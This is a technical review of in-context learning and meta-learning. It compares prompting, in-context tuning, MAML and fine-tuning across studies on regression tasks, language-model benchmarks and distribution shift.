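A frozen learner without a guarantee can still succeed on unfamiliar tasks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a bandit experiment, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The best options in the test were the opposite of those in training, yet the frozen agent improved as its history grew, which memorised training tasks can't explain. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that early frozen agents generalised only a little out of distribution and later ones much more strongly.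 Architecture may be part of the reason. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), VariBAD's total reward on unfamiliar locomotion tasks varied between −100 and −300, while TrMRL, a transformer that attends to its past interactions, stayed around −100.

Adding a gradient step to a frozen learner now has some theory behind it. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed a one-layer linear transformer that predicts a linear function with $d$ coefficients from $n$ noiseless examples. After pretraining on randomly drawn coefficients, its squared error on a new task, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero, is

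$$\frac{d + 1}{n + d + 1}$$

This falls towards zero as $n$ grows, however unusual the new coefficients are, so frozen weights generalise to new tasks here. But the best weights depend on $n$. Frozen weights pretrained with $n = d$ predict about five times the true value when the prompt is ten times as long.

One gradient step on $k$ further examples of the new task lowers the error by about

$$\frac{k}{k + d} \cdot \frac{d^3}{(n + d)^3}$$

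With $n = d$ and many coefficients, the frozen error is 0.50. One gradient step on $d$ further examples reduces it to about 0.44, and a single step cannot reduce it below 0.375, however many further examples it uses. Once $k$ passes a threshold, a step from zero weights works better than a step from the pretrained weights, so the learned prior again hurts performance. Gozeten and colleagues found similar behaviour in a multilayer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture. Gradient training on the new table also let TabPFN perform equally well with a third to a fifth as many examples.

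Building the gradient steps into the learner avoids having to decide when to start them. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a context-based agent whose memory is a small model. At every time step, including at test time, the memory takes a gradient step to predict one learned encoding of the latest observation, action and reward from another. Because this step does not need a non-zero reward, the memory keeps changing when MAML's weights would not.

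Najar and colleagues tested METTA on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using whole families of tasks that were absent from training. METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time, and its lead over the other methods, which included MAML, RL² and VariBAD, was especially large on these families. The researchers ran the competing methods with default settings, which may have widened the gap. METTA isn't consistent in Finn's sense, because its memory weights reset at the start of each episode, leaving only a summary of each earlier one, and the network that chooses the actions stays frozen.

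## Small transformers tested outside their training tasks

Because nobody can list the tasks in GPT-3's training text, researchers train small transformers from scratch on tasks they generate themselves, usually mathematical functions. Each training prompt uses a different, randomly chosen function. It contains inputs paired with that function's outputs, then a new input whose output the model learns to predict. Once the weights are frozen, researchers can test the model on functions or inputs as far from the training range as they like.

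### Matching least squares

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture and 9.5 million weights on 32 million linear functions of 20 variables. Each function is a task defined by 20 coefficients $w$, and its output for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$. The training coefficients and inputs both came from normal distributions centered on zero.

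Least squares, the standard method for such problems, picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, it recovers the function exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always predicting zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The transformer can't have relied on memorized training functions, because the closest of the 32 million would still have given an error of about 0.2.

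Garg and colleagues then rescaled either the coefficients (a task shift) or the inputs (an input shift). The table gives the error after 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 (as in training) | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Inputs | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

Tripling either the coefficients or the inputs triples the outputs, but the transformer's error was about 20 times as large when the inputs were tripled as when the coefficients were. Least squares would have made no error in any of these cases.

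In another experiment, Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on small neural networks with one hidden layer and tested it on linear functions. They compared it with a network of the same kind, trained by gradient descent on the examples in each prompt. The shift is mild because a one-hidden-layer network can represent any linear function exactly, but gradient descent still made better use of extra examples. The transformer's error was slightly lower with 20 examples (0.34 against 0.37), but with 100 examples it was 0.01, against 0.003 for the network.

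### Which input shifts break a transformer

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) tested when in-context regression fails. They used ten inputs, each averaging 0 in training, and raised the average to 2 for a "mild" shift and 4 for a "severe" one. The transformers' error grew but remained limited under the mild shift, while under the severe shift the models no longer learned from the examples.

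The mild shift is already quite large. The squared length of an input averages 10 in training and 50 after the shift, and an input that long would appear about once in four million training draws. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also proved that a model that minimises the training loss must match least squares, or its counterpart for noisy data, on prompts that training covers. The loss does not constrain the model on other prompts, where its predictions depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

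To test how much the architecture matters, the transformers were compared with a simpler model made of feed-forward networks. One network turns each example into a vector, a second estimates the coefficients from the average of these vectors, and a third combines this estimate with the new input. The order of the examples cannot affect the answer, which suits the task, but the transformers were still closer to least squares within the training range. The simpler model became erratic under the mild shift and failed too under the severe one. A model's ranking within the training range did not predict its ranking outside it, so ordinary validation scores would be a poor guide to which model to trust on shifted inputs.

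### Functions outside the training mixture

Language models train on many kinds of task at once. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, imitated this by training transformers on mixtures of function families. In one mixture, half the prompts used linear functions with 20 non-zero coefficients and half used linear functions with only two. After 16 examples, the transformer trained on this mixture did about as well on each family as one trained on that family alone, so it needed almost no extra examples to identify the family from the prompt. A transformer trained on only one of the families did badly on the other, although both are linear.

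Yadlowsky and colleagues next trained a transformer on functions of one variable, some of them straight lines and the others cosine waves. It predicted both kinds well. When they added a line and a wave together, it predicted well only if one of the two dominated. With substantial amounts of both, its predictions were erratic and had little to do with the examples in the prompt.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one prompt in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer handled fairly rare frequencies well but broke down as they became so rare that they hardly appeared in training. The researchers conclude that in-context learning depends more on how well training covers the space of functions than on any general ability to learn.

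### How varied the training tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much task coverage is enough for generalization, using linear functions of ten inputs. They fixed the length of the coefficient vector at 1, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap, which contains every point within a certain angle of a fixed pole. A 15° cap contains only very similar tasks, and a 180° cap is the whole sphere.

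Twelve transformers were trained, one for each cap from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, on prompts of up to 50 examples. Each was then tested on tasks in narrow bands at every distance from the pole, out to the opposite side of the sphere.

Transformers trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, they did equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost directly opposite the pole. With noisy outputs, this change happened at about 135°. The angle was the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers, and the number of inputs hardly affected it.

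The required coverage is larger than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere, so these transformers generalised to the remaining 6% of tasks. In three dimensions the same cap contains 75%. The partial success with narrower caps is in some ways more impressive. With caps of 45° (less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere) or wider, the transformers did better on the opposite side of the sphere than an ideal Bayesian learner with the cap as its prior. Such a learner can never estimate a task outside the cap, just as the learner with slopes between 0 and 2 could never reach a slope of 3. The transformers avoided this limit because training did not make them perfect Bayesian learners.

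Training on a narrow cap also helped when the prompt contained few examples. On tasks inside the cap, these transformers beat least squares because training had already given them a rough estimate of the answer. Transformers trained on wide caps lacked this information and performed about as well as least squares.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048, training 480 transformers in all. With few tasks, a transformer fitted those tasks and failed on all others. With many tasks from a narrow cap, it generalised within the cap. It generalised to the whole sphere only when there were many tasks, spread widely enough. The team found similar transitions, at angles of 60° to 135°, in a classification task and in small nonlinear networks.

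Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation based on the span of the training tasks, meaning all the tasks that can be made by adding and rescaling them. They proved that if some training tasks use only the first five inputs and others only the next five, a one-layer transformer with simplified attention will handle every mixture of the two groups, given a long enough prompt, even though no training task mixes them. A small GPT-2 model did the same in their experiments.

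The result also held for curves. A GPT-2 model trained on three fixed curves one at a time, each at random heights, could predict sums of the three. By contrast, Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed on a line plus a wave, probably because the waves also varied in frequency, so estimating a few heights was not enough.

A real transformer can fail on a new task even when the task lies in the span of its training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained one on tasks from a 15° cap, which spans all ten dimensions, and it failed on tasks outside the cap.

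### Gradient descent in the forward pass

Several groups have argued that transformers learn in context by carrying out gradient descent internally, in the forward pass, which is the ordinary computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a simple construction. Start a linear model with all its coefficients at zero and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error of $N$ examples. Its prediction for a new input $x^*$ is then

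$$y^* = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x^*)$$

An attention layer computes something very similar. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position, and uses the results to weight a sum of "value" vectors. If the keys are the example inputs $x_i$, the values are the labels $y_i$ and the query is $x^*$, the layer computes the formula above. This is exact only without the softmax, which standard attention uses to make the weights positive and sum to 1.

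The same layer can subtract the part of each example's label that the step has fitted. The next layer then takes a second step on what is left, so a transformer with $K$ layers can take $K$ gradient steps. The linear model being trained is stored only in the activations.

Von Oswald and colleagues also found this solution in trained transformers. After they corrected for scale, the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on regression tasks matched the construction. Its errors also matched those of gradient descent when the inputs or coefficients were rescaled beyond the training range. Deeper transformers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also rescales the inputs at each step.

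On sine curves, a transformer block closely matched a meta-learned network that takes one gradient step on its last layer, as in Raghu and colleagues' ANIL. The two approaches to few-shot learning were nearly equivalent in this small setting.

Other researchers agree that transformers run some learning algorithm but disagree about which. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* reports that trained transformers closely match gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. *Learning without training* (2025) rewrote the effect of a context as a change to a transformer's weights and compared it with real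 gradient steps on the same examples. The two weight changes pointed in similar directions and lowered the error similarly.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

All these transformers were trained on prompts of numerical examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the results show only that some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent. The results don't show whether training on next-word prediction over ordinary text produces such weights.

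One study tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on four text-classification datasets. The model either received up to eight demonstrations in the prompt, or was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations for 200 passes and then given the question without them. The study compared the accuracy of the two versions and the ten words to which each assigned the highest probability.

The two versions behaved differently by every measure. Prompting was usually more accurate. Two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders produced more similar word probabilities than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning needed far more data to do well:

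| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 42% | 69% |
| Does a passage imply a clause? | 39% | 72% |
| Film reviews | 49% | 75% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 512 examples worked about as well as prompting with a few. The model probably recognised familiar tasks from the prompt, as GPT-3 seems to have done with translation.

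This is strong evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to fine-tuning all its weights. It bears less on von Oswald and colleagues' claim about a few gradient steps on a small model hidden in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this process by fine-tuning part of a single attention layer and again found a gap, but they could not search every possible hidden model.

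Shen and colleagues' argument from order applies more widely. The order of the demonstrations affects LLaMA-7B's answers, as it did GPT-3's, but does not affect a gradient step on the average loss. Some versions of gradient descent take the examples one at a time and so do depend on order, but the two they tested were much less sensitive to it than prompting was.

They also object that the construction needs attention matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, which real language models don't have. This objection is weaker because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, and dense matrices can have a sparse product.

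### Would implicit gradient descent be consistent?

A frozen transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it could take only a fixed number of gradient descent steps, with a step size suited to its training inputs. In-context learning might therefore lack the consistency that researchers attribute to gradient methods, even if every prompted transformer ran gradient descent.

Take one input, a true slope of 3 and many noiseless examples with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average squared input is 1/3, so a single step of size 3 from zero gives exactly the right slope:

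$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 = 3$$

If the inputs range from −2 to 2, the average squared input becomes 4/3, and the same step gives a slope of 12 instead of 3. More examples don't help, because the average stays at 4/3. An engineer running ordinary gradient descent would see the error rise and choose a smaller step, but the frozen transformer can't. Doubling the true slope to 6 with the original inputs does no harm, because the step then gives 6. This may partly explain why Garg and colleagues' transformer coped better with rescaled coefficients than with rescaled inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the same effect in their one-layer transformer. Its error rose steeply on wider inputs, as did that of gradient descent with a fixed step size.

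Kwon and colleagues show mathematically that their one-layer model is not consistent. If the test tasks tilt out of the span of the training tasks by an angle $\theta$, then even with an unlimited prompt and no noise, the model's error is $\sin^2\theta$ times the error from always answering zero, which is a quarter of that error at 30°. The GPT-2 model's error also levelled off above zero. Gradient descent on the coefficients themselves would learn the missing directions from the same examples.

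Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reached a similar conclusion about larger shifts in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that their transformers failed when the prompts changed, in a way that a model running least squares would not, and that the models' behaviour followed the statistics of the training data. Goddard and colleagues point out that Hill, Eyre and Creager's test tasks were orthogonal to the training tasks, which is an especially hard shift.

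Transformers' precision is limited even without a distribution shift. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that transformers' squared error stopped improving at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. An error that small rarely matters in practice, but it means the transformers were not running gradient descent accurately.

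Transformers can learn tasks outside their training range when the training tasks are varied enough, but the experiments don't support the idea that hidden gradient descent guarantees it. It is hard to say how varied the training tasks must be for a language model. Goddard and colleagues could measure the distance between two tasks as an angle, but there is no obvious equivalent for the distance between sorting film reviews and translating Romanian.

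## In-context tuning against MAML in the same language models

The small transformers trained on functions saw only prompts full of examples in training, whereas GPT-3 picked up few-shot learning from ordinary text. The two kinds of training can be combined by training a pretrained language model further on many tasks, each written as a few-shot prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) did this in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* and also ran MAML on the same models and tasks. (They are a different group from Chen and Wang's, which tested MAML on photographs of birds.) Their method beat MAML, but so did ordinary fine-tuning, so the result is weaker evidence for prompting than it first appears.

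### Training a model to use its examples

Each training text for in-context tuning contains an instruction $I_T$ for some task $T$, a few solved examples $S_T$ drawn at random, and one more input $x$. Training raises the probability of the correct answer $y$ to that last input. Over all the data $D_T$ for the task, the loss is

$$L_T(\theta) = \sum_{(x, y) \in D_T} -\log p_\theta(y \mid I_T, S_T, x)$$

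and the total loss adds this up over the training tasks. At test time the weights stay frozen, and the model reads a new task in the same layout. It might train on sorting news stories and spotting definitions, for example, and then have to label a film review after reading five labelled ones. This is the outer loop of a context-based meta-learner, so training needs no second derivatives.

Chen and colleagues compared in-context tuning with four alternatives. Raw prompting gives the examples to the pretrained model without further training. Instruction tuning trains on the same tasks with the instruction but no examples, and also omits examples at test time. Instruction tuning plus fine-tuning adds gradient steps on the new task's examples. First-order MAML takes the same kind of steps from meta-learned starting weights, so comparing it with instruction tuning plus fine-tuning shows the effect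 of meta-learning those weights.

One set of tasks, LAMA, consists of 29 factual relations, such as a country and its capital. The model sees a subject and must pick the right object from a vocabulary of 21,000 words. Chen and colleagues removed the most common answers because models were gaining accuracy by copying answers from the examples. They split the relations into eight groups and tested on each in turn, after training on six of the others and using the remaining one to choose settings. LAMA mostly measures task recognition, because five examples can show the model which relation is meant but can't supply the capital of a sixth country.

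The other set, BinaryClfs, has 204 yes/no classification tasks covering sentiment, topic, stance and more, of which 73 are test tasks. Chen and colleagues grouped similar tasks and kept tasks similar to the test tasks out of training. The resulting task shift is fairly mild, since every task is still a yes/no question about an English text. There was no input shift, because the examples and the test questions came from the same dataset.

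### Five-shot results

LAMA scores below are the percentage of first guesses that were right. BinaryClfs scores are ROC-AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model had five examples of the new task in every row except the instruction-tuning one.

| Method | BERT-Base, LAMA | BERT-Large, LAMA | GPT-2 Medium, BinaryClfs | GPT-2 Large, BinaryClfs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompting | 14.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
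| Instruction tuning, no examples | 14.6 | 18.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| First-order MAML | 16.9 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning plus fine-tuning | 20.0 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | 19.6 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

In-context tuning beat MAML by 2.7 to 5.9 points. It differed from ordinary fine-tuning by 0.4 points in every column, and fine-tuning scored higher on BERT-Base. Updating the weights on five examples with ordinary fine-tuning therefore worked about as well as including them in the prompt. On GPT-2 Large, MAML with five examples did worse than instruction tuning with none.

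Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning mostly outperformed MAML in the image-recognition experiments. Here, too, training on the tasks directly, without an inner loop, gave a better starting point for gradient steps than MAML did.

### Why MAML fell behind

Chen and colleagues argue that in-context tuning does better because it makes better use of pretrained language models' existing ability to match patterns in their input. Some of their results fit this. With in-context tuning and no instruction, BERT-Large scored 9.3 on LAMA with no examples and 22.9 with five, so the model was inferring the relation from the pairs. On DeBERTa-XLarge, their largest model, with 900 million weights, in-context tuning beat fine-tuning at every number of examples, by 1.7 points on average. They did not run MAML on that model.

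The pattern-matching explanation doesn't fit the rest of the table well. If GPT-2 Large were already good at matching patterns, raw prompting should have worked reasonably well, but it scored 8 points below the instruction-tuned model that saw no examples. Fine-tuning doesn't use pattern matching, yet it nearly tied with in-context tuning. Pattern matching may account for the small lead on DeBERTa, but it can't explain why MAML lost to another gradient method.

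MAML's settings are a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues tried one, two or four inner steps for MAML, but between 5 and 40 passes over the examples for fine-tuning. They also used the same learning rate for MAML's inner and outer loops. The outer loop takes many steps and needs a small rate, but an inner loop of at most four steps probably needs a larger one to change the weights enough. For fine-tuning, they tuned the new task's learning rate separately. More steps per task raised MAML's accuracy on the bird photographs and might have done so here.

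MAML also has a reputation for instability, which Chen and colleagues mention but did not measure. Part of that instability comes from differentiating through the inner loop. *GradMem* (2026), which meta-trains a small memory that gradient steps fill with the contents of a text, reports that extra inner steps can make training less stable because each one deepens this calculation. Chen and colleagues' baseline was first-order MAML, which skips the calculation, so this source of instability can't explain the baseline's problems, although its biased outer gradient might. *MAML-en-LLM* (Sinha, Yue and colleagues, 2024) criticises the baseline for using the first-order approximation and only a single task in each inner step.

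Model size doesn't explain why MAML did worse than in-context tuning, since every method used the same models, but it may affect the size of the gap. Moving from GPT-2 Medium to Large added 2.4 points to both in-context tuning and fine-tuning but only 0.6 to MAML, though this trend comes from just two models.

### MetaICL and unseen domains

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) developed nearly the same method at the same time in *MetaICL*. They used GPT-2 Large, 142 datasets, 16 examples per test task and no instructions. They also tried a "channel" version, which predicts the input from the label. To classify a film review, for example, it computes how probable the review is after the word "positive" and after the word "negative", and picks the label that makes the review more probable.

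Their seven splits range from training and testing on the same kind of task to training on all kinds but one, such as paraphrase detection, and testing on that one. The table gives average scores on the test datasets whose subject matter (finance or medicine, for example) was also absent from training. Scores are accuracy for question answering and macro-averaged F1 for classification, both out of 100.

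| Training tasks → test tasks | MetaICL | Channel MetaICL | Fine-tuned on the new task only | Trained on the other tasks, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small ones | 35.3 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 53.3 |
| Classification → classification | 32.3 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 53.2 |
| All but classification → classification | 28.1 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| Question answering → question answering | 69.9 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 67.9 |
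| All but question answering → question answering | 48.3 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| All but inference → does one sentence follow from another? | 80.1 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 71.8 |
| All but paraphrase → paraphrase detection | 34.0 | 51.0 | 56.6 | 65.6 |

The last column shows fine-tuning without MAML. The model was trained on the other tasks in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on 16 examples. It beat plain MetaICL on four of seven splits and channel MetaICL on five. Over all test datasets, including those from familiar domains, it beat the better MetaICL version on six of seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did better here than in their own tests because it used 16 examples instead of five.

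The results under shift are more mixed. If we take the better MetaICL version in each row, prompting wins four of the seven rows, including three of the four splits where the test tasks were of a kind absent from training. This choice favors MetaICL, because nobody could have known beforehand which version would do better. The rows also rest on very little data, with one test dataset in each of the last two and four in each of the others.

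Training on more varied tasks helped. Min and colleagues trained on 13 varied datasets and, separately, on 13 datasets that covered only sentiment, topic and hate speech. Plain MetaICL scored 45.6 after the varied set and 38.8 after the narrow one. This agrees with the experiments on linear functions, where transformers learned unfamiliar tasks only after training on a wide enough range of tasks.

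### Meta-learned weights and adapters in larger models

Sinha and colleagues added a full second-order MAML loop to MetaICL's training, using GPT-2 Medium. They report that it beat MetaICL on five of seven splits in unseen domains, but they counted a win if either of two MAML versions beat MetaICL. Each version alone won three of seven, and on paraphrase detection both scored about 34 against MetaICL's 60. With the channel models, both MAML versions beat MetaICL on the same four splits.

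These scores come from frozen models reading demonstrations, so MAML was used here to train models for prompting. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues took 16 gradient steps on a new task, but at a learning rate of one ten-millionth. Most scores moved by less than two points, so this test shows little about fast adaptation. MAML training took 12 hours, compared with 5 for MetaICL, and its loss curves were spiky and very sensitive to the learning rate.

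Later work mostly avoids these resource demands by meta-learning only a small LoRA adapter and keeping the model frozen. Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, did this for Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2 (7 billion). Their method, ABMLL, learns a shared probability distribution over adapter weights and penalises each task's adapter for moving away from it. ABMLL needs only 7.6% more memory than ordinary adapter training. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.

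| Test tasks | Ordinary adapter | ABMLL | MetaICL | ABMLL with MetaICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, after other classification tasks | 71.6 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| Classification, after a mixture of tasks | 71.4 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 78.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 85.2 |
| Paraphrase detection | 59.9 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 68.1 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 76.1 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 80.2 |

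A meta-learned initialization beat an ordinary one in every row, contrary to the GPT-2 results. So did an initialization from Reptile, a simpler meta-learner that takes several gradient steps on a task and then moves the shared initialization part of the way towards the result. All the methods took only five gradient steps on the new task, which suits an initialization trained for five steps. Ordinary adapters might catch up with more steps, as fine-tuning seems to have done in Chen and colleagues' tests.

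ABMLL beat MetaICL on the two classification splits, but it tied or lost on the three splits where the test tasks differed more from the training tasks. On paraphrase detection with Qwen2, MetaICL scored 76.2 and ABMLL 66.1. This is modest evidence that putting examples in the prompt works better when the task shift is larger. Combining the two methods worked best in most cases. It raised Llama 3's accuracy on legal questions from 77.1% to 79.5%, although the training tasks had little to do with law. On chemistry questions, the gain was half a point for Llama 3 and five points for Qwen2.

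In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) found a much sharper limit on how far a meta-learned starting point transfers. They trained the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 so that one gradient step on a passage would have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. The inner loop learns from the passage by predicting its words, and the outer loop compares the updated model's answers with those the original model gives with the passage in its prompt. The passages contain information rather than worked examples, so this isn't few-shot learning in the usual sense, but it uses MAML's two loops.

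On questions about Wikipedia passages, the ordinary model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after a gradient step on it. Meta-learning all the weights raised accuracy after the gradient step to 58.6%, and meta-learning a LoRA adapter raised it to 72.0%. These figures are from a version that used the correct answers as the outer loop's targets, which gave almost the same results. The researchers then meta-trained the model on a different task, continuing Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned it on the question-answering format. It scored 47.8% after a gradient step, so almost none of the benefit carried over. They suspect that a longer run on more varied data would transfer better, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

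Recent designs use meta-learned gradient steps where many small tasks occur naturally. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) adapts a shared adapter to each task on a few examples, then updates the shared adapter with the combined gradients from further examples of every task. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats each user as a task and uses MAML to find starting weights for a model that learns to predict that user's preferences from a few judgements. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) meta-learns both the starting weights and the step sizes, so that a single update on some documents helps the model answer questions about them. Tandon and colleagues use a similar outer loop for reading long texts. These designs rely on new users or documents resembling those in training, so their aim is much narrower than coping with unfamiliar tasks.

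### Several tasks in one prompt

A model can also get better at learning from examples without weight updates. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, gave a version of GPT-3 up to five regression tasks in a row within one prompt. Each task had five points from a different straight line, with slopes averaging −2 and intercepts near −100. GPT-3 initially predicted rising lines with positive values. After two tasks it predicted falling lines, and after three it predicted intercepts near −100. Its error on new tasks fell accordingly.

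They found the same thing with slot machines. The model chose between two machines for ten rounds, then moved to a new pair. The true average payoff was 0. The model's estimate was about 545 before the first pair and about 6 after several pairs. By then it chose about as well as a rule that always picks the machine with the best results so far.

Earlier tasks in the prompt can thus correct a bad prior from pretraining, the problem that the learner with slopes between 0 and 2 could not overcome. The improvement depended on each new task resembling the previous ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test a rising line after five falling ones, where the adapted prior would presumably have hurt.

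### Prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change with the choice, order or wording of the prompt's contents. Chen and colleagues measured it by splitting the variance of the scores into parts due to the wording of the instruction, the choice of examples, and the order of a fixed set of examples. The table compares raw prompting with in-context tuning.

| Source of variance | Model and tasks | Raw prompting | In-context tuning |
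|---|---|---|---|
| Order of examples | BERT-Base, LAMA | 1.82 | 0.66 |
| Order of examples | GPT-2 Large, BinaryClfs | 8.84 | 1.58 |
| Choice of examples | BERT-Base, LAMA | 3.74 | 1.78 |
| Choice of examples | GPT-2 Large, BinaryClfs | 20.33 | 11.62 |

Averaged over the two GPT-2 models, variance from the order of examples fell by 83% and variance from the choice of examples by 40%, probably because training showed the model many random selections and orders for the same question, so it learned to give the same answer regardless. Order carries no information about these tasks, so a model can learn to ignore it completely, but the choice of examples does, and some sets of five are less helpful than others. Sensitivity to the instruction's wording fell less, by 19% on average on LAMA, and it rose slightly for BERT-Large with two examples.

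Fine-tuning is also sensitive to the choice of examples. Min and colleagues repeated every test with five different sets of 16 examples. In unseen domains, the model trained on other tasks and then fine-tuned scored 7.1 points below its average with the worst set, compared with 2.1 points for plain MetaICL and 2.7 for channel MetaICL. After in-context tuning, prompting was less sensitive to the examples than fine-tuning, even where fine-tuning had the higher average.

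Newer models without this training are still sensitive to the order of examples, though much less than the small GPT-3 model whose accuracy ranged from 54% to 93%. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights, along with OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano. For each dataset, they ran ten sets of examples in ten orders. Changing the order moved accuracy by a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points on average, and changing the examples moved it by 2.3. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that, with many demonstrations, order had little effect on classification but still mattered on reasoning problems with worked solutions.

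Someone with spare labelled data can search for a good order for the examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on a separate labelled set and found one nearly as good as the best possible, but scores levelled off only with about 250 labelled examples, which is enough to consider fine-tuning instead. The best order for school mathematics problems also did no better than a random one on competition problems, and vice versa, so tuning a prompt on familiar data does little to help when the data change.

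## One model, prompted and fine-tuned, on shifted test data

When studies prompted and fine-tuned the same model on the same examples, most of prompting's apparent advantage on unfamiliar data disappeared. The belief in that advantage comes partly from earlier studies that compared very large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. The later studies used ordinary fine-tuning, without meta-learned starting weights.

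### Question answering beyond Wikipedia

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on questions about a passage of text. Models that needed training data or demonstrations got them from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. The models then answered questions from 15 other datasets, including ones on Amazon reviews, medical articles, film plots and English exams from China. The score was F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Humans score around 95 on SQuAD.

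Nearly every model did worse on the other 15 datasets than on SQuAD. Models that scored higher on SQuAD usually scored higher on the others too, so a high score on the others may only mean that the model is better in general. Awadalla and colleagues therefore fitted a trend line to the fully fine-tuned models, relating their SQuAD scores to their average scores on the other datasets. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that line.

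Suppose fully fine-tuned models that score 70 on SQuAD average 45 on shifted test data, and those that score 90 average 65. A prompted model that scores 70 on SQuAD and 55 on the shifted data then has an effective robustness of 55 − 45 = 10. If fine-tuning raises both scores, to 90 and 67, its effective robustness falls to 67 − 65 = 2.

Prompted models were well above the trend line, with or without demonstrations. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-style models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. However, the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best prompted model on SQuAD and about the same on the other datasets. The prompted models look robust partly because they were never specialised for SQuAD.

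On one dataset, SearchQA, which pairs Jeopardy! questions with search results, prompting added robustness only for GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. These were two of the larger prompted models, so some of prompting's robustness may come from model size.

### How fine-tuning picks up shortcuts

Brown and colleagues argued that narrow fine-tuning encourages a model to rely on spurious correlations, also called shortcuts. The best-known case involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training sets, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. Such a model will wrongly accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". HANS is a test set of pairs like this one, on which guessing scores 50%.

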